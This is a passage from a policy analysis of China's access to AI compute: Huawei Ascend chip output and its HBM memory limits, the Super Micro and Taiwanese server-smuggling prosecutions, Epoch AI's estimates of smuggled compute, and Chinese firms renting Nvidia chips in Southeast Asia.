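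*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that the figure was more than two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Even the higher count is enough for only 1.45 million 910C chips, which use two dies each. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 a die at the higher count.

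On paper, TSMC had a customer it was allowed to serve, and nobody had to prove who would end up with the chips. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department reversed the burden of proof by requiring contract manufacturers to presume that any processor made on a 16-nanometre process or finer was a restricted AI chip. The presumption no longer held if the chip's designer was approved, or if a trusted packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

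The rule could not recover the dies already in China. A year after the discovery, TechInsights still found TSMC's dies in several 910Cs, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by mid-2026. They also believed Huawei was still getting other data-centre processors from TSMC through intermediaries, though nobody has confirmed this.

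### What SMIC can make instead

Without EUV machines, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation. Large dies are a particular problem for SMIC. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of fatal defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres as an example and assumes that 70% of them work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of dies measuring 400 square millimetres.

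This probably explains the design of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip of 2026, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Compared with the 910C, which it replaces, the 950 gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but each chip contains 40% less silicon. The 950 does 8-bit arithmetic at half the speed of an H100. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, but at 16 bits it reaches almost 80% of an H100's speed, based on the figures in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. By this measure the 950 is weaker than the 910C, though it can use the low-precision formats in which developers increasingly run their models.

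Nvidia's chips are much faster than Huawei's. The B300, from the generation before Rubin, can do 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, while the Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion. Rubin can do 35 quadrillion, 17.5 times the 950's figure. Epoch AI expected the gap to reach that size in 2027, but in September 2026, after that forecast, Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei says each generation will roughly double the performance of the last. If the 960DT does that on schedule, Rubin will be about nine times as fast as Huawei's newest chip.

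However, Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same process as the 950. The extra performance would then have to come mostly from larger dies or more dies per package, so each chip would use more of SMIC's output.

SMIC appears to have capacity to spare. Patel and colleagues forecast that its advanced lines would process about 60,000 wafers a month by 2026 and 80,000 by 2027. A wafer holds around 140 dies the size of those in the Ascend 950, and at a 35% yield about 50 of them work. A million chips with two dies each would therefore need roughly 40,000 wafers, or three weeks of SMIC's advanced output at the 2026 rate. Phone processors compete for the same lines, and some packages fail after their dies have passed testing, but neither problem is large enough to explain why Huawei makes so few chips.

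### Why memory limits output

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that HBM had become the main constraint on Huawei's production. They estimated that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for all the processors China could make, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. China's requests in trade talks also suggest this. Its negotiators asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

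The United States announced those controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Chinese buyers had expected the controls for months, and the delay let Samsung keep shipping in the last weeks, which helped bring China's stockpile to about 13 million stacks.

Each stack in the stockpile held 16 gigabytes and a 910C has 128 gigabytes, so one chip takes eight stacks. The 13 million stacks therefore held enough memory for about 1.6 million 910Cs, the figure Patel and colleagues cite.

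Huawei could not have made that many. Epoch AI assumes that it received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and that one package in five failed in assembly. Each working 910C then used up ten stacks, and each 910B, with half the memory, used up five. By the end of 2025, Huawei had taken about 6.1 million stacks for 610,000 910Cs and 1.5 million for 300,000 910Bs. That left 2.8 million stacks for 2026:

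2.8 million ÷ 10 = 280,000 chips.

Epoch AI raises its estimate to 430,000 chips because smuggled memory may have saved part of the stockpile in 2025, though it calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. It expects the stockpile to be gone by the end of 2026 with or without the smuggled memory.

Huawei will then depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI more recently estimated that Chinese HBM, including a small amount from XMC, will equip about 240,000 Ascend chips that year.

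SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' work, estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the US list of restricted companies, but as of September 2025 it had not been. Its HBM is about two generations behind the best, and other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also want a share of it.

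Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would not reach a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei now looks likely to beat that figure easily, mainly because it found a use for slower memory. About half of its 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which seem to use memory similar to that in phones and laptops. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second between memory and processor, compared with 4 terabytes for the 950DT, the version with HBM.

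A language model first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. It then generates its answer piece by piece, fetching its parameters again for each piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for the prompt and the 950DT for the answer, which lets it run models with much less HBM. Training benefits less, because modern reinforcement learning has the model generate large amounts of text and learn from the results. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for that.

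### How much compute this adds up to

Epoch AI calculates how many chips each source of memory allows and converts them into H100-equivalents. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million. Huawei therefore makes just under 4% as much compute as Nvidia, with an uncertainty range that extends up to 6%. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which gives some outside support to the chip count.

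Epoch AI estimates that chips with Chinese HBM will provide about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The true figure could be higher because this estimate excludes chips with smuggled or slower memory. Huawei plans to release a 960PR in the third quarter of 2027, which would also be excluded if it uses slower memory, as the 950PR seems to.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that if no US chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The range depends on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated at 4-bit or 8-bit precision. The institute's earlier estimate was 31 times.

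*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) makes assumptions more favourable to Huawei, under which it produces two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output of compute still falls from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output grows faster.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ascends with memory from every source | Under 4% of Nvidia's compute |
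| Epoch AI, 2028 | Ascends with Chinese HBM only | About 1% of Nvidia's compute |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | Chinese and US production, without exports or smuggling | 2–5% of US compute |
| McGuire, 2027 | Four million Ascends | 2% of Nvidia's compute |
| Epoch AI, 2030, optimistic case | Eighteen times as many Chinese wafers for HBM as in 2026 | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, and any error in them would affect both estimates. But CXMT would have to produce many times more HBM than SemiAnalysis expects before Huawei came near Nvidia.

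*Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic about China. It expects Chinese AI processors to stop depending on foreign supply in 2027 or 2028, and the most advanced memory to follow in 2028. It cites the rise in Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips, from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. But revenue is a poor guide to compute, because buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips will pay more for worse ones. The revenue figures are also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives $7.5 billion for the whole of 2025, and Futurum's figure for the last quarter alone is almost two-thirds of that.

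A supplier with even a small fraction of Nvidia's output could defeat a ban on all large training runs. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output could support about thirty simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would be enough for four.

### Whether the chips can train a leading model

According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. One difficulty with Ascend chips is that CANN, Huawei's software for programming them, is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA.

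DeepSeek's V4, released as a preview in April 2026, runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that they were also used for part of its training. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that Huawei did not specify which part. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of words or word fragments, takes far more compute than the fine-tuning that follows. If Ascend chips were used only for fine-tuning, V4 is little evidence that they could train a leading model from the start.

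DeepSeek's next purchase suggests that it trusts Huawei's chips to run models. It plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. They amount to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times what a 10²⁶ FLOP training run needs, but DeepSeek intends to use them for inference.

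Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips with fast optical connections. According to SemiAnalysis, it has about five times as many chips as Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system and almost twice the total computing power. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that customers have installed more than 1,000 such systems. If each has 384 chips, the total is more than half the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make in 2025.

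A newer system is meant to connect 8,192 chips, but Huawei can't give every pair of them a full-speed link. The system's performance will depend on whether software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge this.

More chips also mean higher costs for buildings and power. Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of older Ascends, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Horinger's computing equipment draws 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At Horinger's rates, a site for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost $2.3 billion, compared with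 $1.5 billion at New Carlisle's, and would need about 60 megawatts before cooling. A large state or one of China's biggest technology companies could afford that.

### Whether Huawei sells abroad

If Huawei exported Ascend chips in volume, countries without chip factories would have a supplier that Washington does not control. By September 2026 nobody had confirmed a completed export. In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors, but only of its second-best model, because it could not make enough of its best, the 910C. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei has since offered Egypt 2,008 chips, 1,408 of them from the 950 series for training. The US State Department responded by trying to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

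On paper, Egypt's training cluster would have the computing power of about 700 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, it could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six weeks, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than a year.

Malaysia could become a larger customer. It is leaning towards Huawei's chips for a $494 million programme to keep national data under its own control, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) notes that the government had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear. If Malaysia spent the whole budget at Horinger's cost per H100-equivalent, it would get about 6,000 H100-equivalents, roughly twice what a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs.

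The United States can't stop Huawei from shipping chips to willing buyers, so it tries to discourage people from buying them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance on advanced Chinese AI chips that named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The department reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made these chips with American technology in breach of export rules. Anyone, in any country, who knowingly buys, sells or uses an item involved in such a breach can face US penalties. The department first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US rules, then changed the wording to a warning about the risk.

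The guidance came out before Huawei announced the 950, but the same reasoning could apply to any chip that SMIC makes with American tools. The threat is strongest against companies that sell to American customers or want to keep buying from Nvidia. Governments have less to fear from prosecution, though they could lose access to US chips. Malaysia's government regards the choice as purely commercial, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026). Malaysia's would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

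Huawei's shortage of chips probably limits exports more than the guidance does. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders, and every chip that goes abroad leaves one fewer for them. Beijing may still want a few symbolic sales. But a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take about 58,000 950DTs, close to a fifth of Huawei's estimated 2026 production of that chip. A foreign buyer would need Beijing's consent to take so many.

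For now this route is open mainly to the Chinese state and to the large Chinese companies that Huawei chooses to supply. They need billions of dollars, plenty of electricity and engineers who can get a long training run to work on immature software. A government friendly to China could buy enough chips to run existing models or train small ones if it accepted the risk of US penalties. Most other actors who want a large cluster, including some whom US rules bar from having Nvidia's chips, will look for those chips instead.

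## Smuggled Nvidia servers and the Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people connected with it: Wally Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president; Steven Chang, general manager of the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to break export-control law, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the government.

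The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* centres on a Southeast Asian buyer that the court papers call Company-1. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 ordered servers as if for itself and sent them on to customers in China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies the company as OBON, of Bangkok.

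Company-1 paid roughly $2.5 billion for all the servers it bought in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often mistake that total for the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, a figure that covers only servers assembled in the United States. They also allege that Company-1 diverted most of what it ordered, which would mean more than $1.25 billion in total.

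Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, assuming half were B200s from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. At that rate, $510 million paid for about 29,000 H100-equivalents. If prosecutors are right, a single intermediary moved enough compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three weeks.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, one of them conspiring to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in August that an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme, according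 to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

### Which checks failed

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed Company-1's growing purchases, put shipments on hold and started audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). On this account, people responsible for sales could overrule the compliance staff.

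The evidence that Company-1 had room for the servers included leases that prosecutors say were false. Super Micro's auditors visited a warehouse in August 2025, and a US Commerce Department officer carried out an inspection in December. Prosecutors say the auditors and the officer were shown non-working replicas, and that the real servers were already in China. An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers can't tell whether a server works. The December inspection also came seven months after the $510 million of shipments, so it couldn't have stopped them even if it had detected the replicas.

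Electricity would have been harder to fake. At the 1.4 kilowatts of data-centre power per H100 assumed earlier, 80,000 chips would need about 112 megawatts, and B200s would need more. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON did not have the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases required. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres operating.

Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity for America and not a "red flag". It said servers can help a young company raise money and secure space. That is a fair answer for a company's first order, since many buyers order chips before their buildings are ready. It is much less convincing after a year or more of deliveries that would have filled a large share of the country's capacity. Asking the local electricity supplier about the buyer's connection would have taken very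 little effort.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the Taiwanese case

In December 2025 US prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said the network used false shipping papers, so the weak point was that customs relied on the exporter's own description of the goods. Hao Global, a Texas company in the case, pleaded guilty. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from Hao Global as having reached China, worth about $60 million at the H100's launch price. The $160 million includes attempted exports, so adding up the sums announced in different cases would overstate how much was exported.

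Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to mainland China. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* reports that Nvidia had to approve each buyer, both companies reviewed a statement of who would use the servers and for what, and an order for eight or more required a site visit. Prosecutors say that, to evade these checks, one Super Micro employee told the buyer in advance what the reviewers would ask for and the Nvidia manager concealed that the money came from a company in mainland China.

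Super Micro approved the sale of 130 servers with B300 chips. The first two batches, 66 servers in all, went to China. Customs officers stopped 56 of the remaining 64. If each server held the usual eight chips, the 74 that got through had about as much computing power as 1,500 H100s, roughly half of what a 10²⁵ FLOP training run needs.

The organisers allegedly made $21.2 million after paying for the servers, or almost $290,000 on each. The two Super Micro employees received bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* notes that the case may be the first in which an Nvidia employee has faced legal action over smuggling. Taiwan has not accused Nvidia or Super Micro itself of wrongdoing.

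The Taiwanese case is far smaller than the American one, but in both, employees who stood to gain from the sales allegedly supplied some of the information that reviewers relied on. More forms and site visits would not help much if the same people could still prepare the answers.

### How Epoch AI estimates the hidden total

Known cases are a poor measure of smuggling because they leave out smugglers who weren't caught. Epoch AI therefore estimates the compute smuggled into China through 2025 in two ways. It counts chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains, and it separately counts chips on sale inside China, where selling them is legal even if exporting them from the United States was not.

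Epoch lists allegations from court cases and investigative journalism that cover about 157,000 missing chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of that compute. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres.

Some of these chips may not have reached China. Epoch assumes that between half and all of Company-1's servers did, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then reduces the total by about 20% because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has been detected. Its median guess for that share is 25%.

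The midpoints show how the calculation works. Three-quarters of the Super Micro compute is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, half of Megaspeed's is 55,000, and the remaining cases add 30,000:

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

Epoch instead runs a simulation that draws each uncertain number at random many times. The median result is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is below the 282,000 in the list because the simulation allows for some of the allegations being wrong.

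Nearly all of this range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The midpoint calculation would give 190,000 if investigators had found 80% of smuggling, and 1.5 million if they had found 10%. Epoch had no data on how often chip smugglers get caught, so it drew on research on tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% is.

It's unclear how well those rates carry over. A 25% rate means that for every H100-equivalent in the known cases, three more remain hidden. That is plausible for small dealers but seems less likely for operations as large as Company-1's, which leave records with banks, shippers and manufacturers. But prosecutors date the Super Micro scheme to around October 2023, almost two and a half years before it became public. Another operation of similar size could have been running all that time. Since then, US authorities have also arrested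 Greg Lui over servers containing $300 million worth of AI chips, according to Engadget. His case is not on Epoch's list.

The estimate from the Chinese market multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors claiming to sell restricted chips, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops making the same claim. Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors for that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, for a total of about 120,000 chips. A few very large vendors could raise the total considerably.

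Epoch allows for a higher maximum between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in those months. Epoch also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips never pass through a dealer. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

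The 18% guess is this method's only allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The method could also count chips twice if dealers sell to one another and each includes them in its turnover. Dealers also have a reason to exaggerate when they talk to reporters or possible customers.

Epoch combines the two estimates by averaging their simulation results, giving more weight to the missing-chips estimate. The final median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging makes this range narrower than either original range, which is justified only if the two estimates tend to be wrong for different reasons. They partly rely on the same cases and the same kind of journalism, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

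### Other estimates and trade records

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). In its model, small shell companies buy from resellers, while larger front companies operate as cloud providers and re-export part of what they buy. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

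As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may advertise the same servers, some may advertise servers they hope to obtain once someone orders them, and large private sales would not appear in public listings.

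ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares all three, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
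| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates are closer for chips than for compute because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were recent models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took its ranges for vendors and sales in 2024 from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the typical vendor, all three estimates would be off in the same direction.

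Trade records are a more independent source. An analyst can compare a country's chip imports with what its data centres could use, or its recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from it. In *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), TrendForce cited Taiwanese figures that put Malaysia's imports of graphics processors at $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, more than the $4.88 billion it imported in all of 2024. The increase led to speculation that some of the processors were being sent on to China.

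The records alone can't settle that. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, and a US rule that would have limited its chip purchases was due to take effect in mid-May, so honest buyers also had a reason to hurry. If a server passes through two countries, both may record it as an import, and adding up their figures would count it twice. A server that crosses the Chinese border under a false description isn't recorded as a server on either side. Gaps in trade statistics can therefore help investigators decide where to look, but can't establish how many chips were smuggled.

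### Nvidia's position and the cost of enforcement

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Two senators quoted the remark in a letter (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Huang had pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. A full rack does, but the Super Micro indictment concerns H100s, H200s and B200s, which manufacturers also sell in much smaller servers.

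Nvidia's statements became more cautious as prosecutors brought more cases. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed export law and never knowingly diverted chips. He attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

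Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not how much. His explanation is plausible, but the Taiwanese prosecutors describe Nvidia itself approving the final buyer, so in at least some sales it can identify buyers beyond its direct customer.

Prices in 2024 and 2025 suggest that many Chinese buyers wanted smuggled Nvidia chips, although the company has also said that Huawei's progress means they don't need to smuggle them. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million.

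Even that premium would not stop a well-funded buyer. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, on Epoch's figures. At one and a half to two times that price, the chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost between $770 million and $1 billion. Because the newer chips provide more compute for the money, that total is no higher than the launch price of 29,000 H100s.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to prevent this. In June 2025 CNAS put BIS's annual budget at $191 million, which also has to pay for controls on many other goods and on exports to Russia. The White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the following year. CNAS estimated that smugglers in three reported cases had probably made about $140 million in profit, more than double the $55 million that BIS spent each year on export enforcement.

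CNAS's proposal to reward people who report violations may work better than funding more inspections, since an inspection took place in the Super Micro case and failed. The proposal is modelled on the US programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalty. CNAS thinks several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, so an informant might receive at least $20 million. Prosecutors in Taiwan say one of the Super Micro employees found out where the servers were going and took a share of the profits instead of reporting it.

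### Who ends up with the chips

If Epoch's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. At the upper end of Epoch's range, the share would be more than half.

Smuggling has not necessarily created many new actors. On Epoch's figures, China had bought legally or produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of compute. That was enough for some forty simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. China's largest technology companies could therefore have trained at that scale without smuggled chips, which let them do more of it with better hardware. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled chips to develop a new model, according to Gulf News' *Jensen Huang admits chips smuggled abroad amid rising scrutiny over Chinese access*. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment at the time.

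The dealers' market is more likely to produce new actors, but smaller ones. A vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is about what a 10²⁴ FLOP run takes. The largest single orders in the press reports were in the low thousands. In one of them, 2,400 H100s went to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, which would not have been on a list of AI developers. That is close to the 2,900 H100s needed for 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about twelve such orders, all delivered to one site.

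An operation the size of Company-1's could supply a cluster like that in weeks. Prosecutors have not publicly identified Company-1's final customers, so the servers may have gone to two or three large companies or to dozens of small ones, and the number of actors depends heavily on which. According to Engadget, operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could hold 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, which suggests that at least some buyers expected to get them in bulk.

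Much less is known about smuggling to other countries. CNAS and Epoch estimated only what reached China, and all the cases described here involve shipments there. Russia has obtained many ordinary American chips through intermediaries since 2022, so the trading networks exist. But China also has a large resale market, experienced engineers and many data centres, and few other countries under US restrictions have all of these. In most of the world, an actor who wants Nvidia's chips can simply buy or rent them.

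The actors who could use smuggling to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model are mostly Chinese companies and the Chinese state. They would need up to about $1 billion for the chips, an intermediary who could deliver tens of thousands of them, a site with 40 megawatts, and engineers who could keep the cluster running without Nvidia's support. They would also need a government that does not enforce American export law. A smaller Chinese company could reach 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP through ordinary dealers for $10 million to $100 million. A foreign state under US restrictions might do the same if it found a willing broker, though there is no public case of this yet.

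## Rented chips in Southeast Asia and the US rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use an advanced Nvidia chip without bringing it into China. It can rent the chip in a Malaysian data centre, send its code and data there over a network, and download the trained model. A rule about where chips may go therefore has little effect on who uses them.

US officials long treated such remote access as outside their rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from BIS that a company selling computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this covered renting them out. A company like ByteDance therefore could not buy Nvidia's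 best chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could apparently rent them from another company that had bought them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

### How much computing power China rents

Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The figure covers data centres of every kind, including some that run social media and online shops, so it doesn't show how many AI chips Chinese companies use there.

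ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count the chips. In April 2026 it estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or roughly one-seventh of the world total, and that rented chips were the largest part:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
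| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated a range for each known cluster, then multiplied the result by a guessed factor to account for undiscovered capacity. Among the known clusters, the greatest uncertainty is about one in Johor that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk also asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power went to Chinese customers, but none would say.

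A colleague separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is some reassurance, though ChinaTalk claims only to be right within a factor of ten. A commenter on the article pointed to another possible check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations a second) at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

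The delay on the connection to China doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk cited it in April as a reason to doubt that they could. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data with one another, but they do it inside the data centre. The customer only has to send the training data and check on progress. China's own limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

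By November ChinaTalk had changed its view. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a new model in which rented chips make up about a fifth of all China's compute, but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced AI models. The article puts the rented clusters at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If that is a fifth of the total, China now has access to about 6 million, more than twice the April estimate. The article also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could have rented or smuggled those chips, and it isn't possible to tell which from the models.

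### Megaspeed

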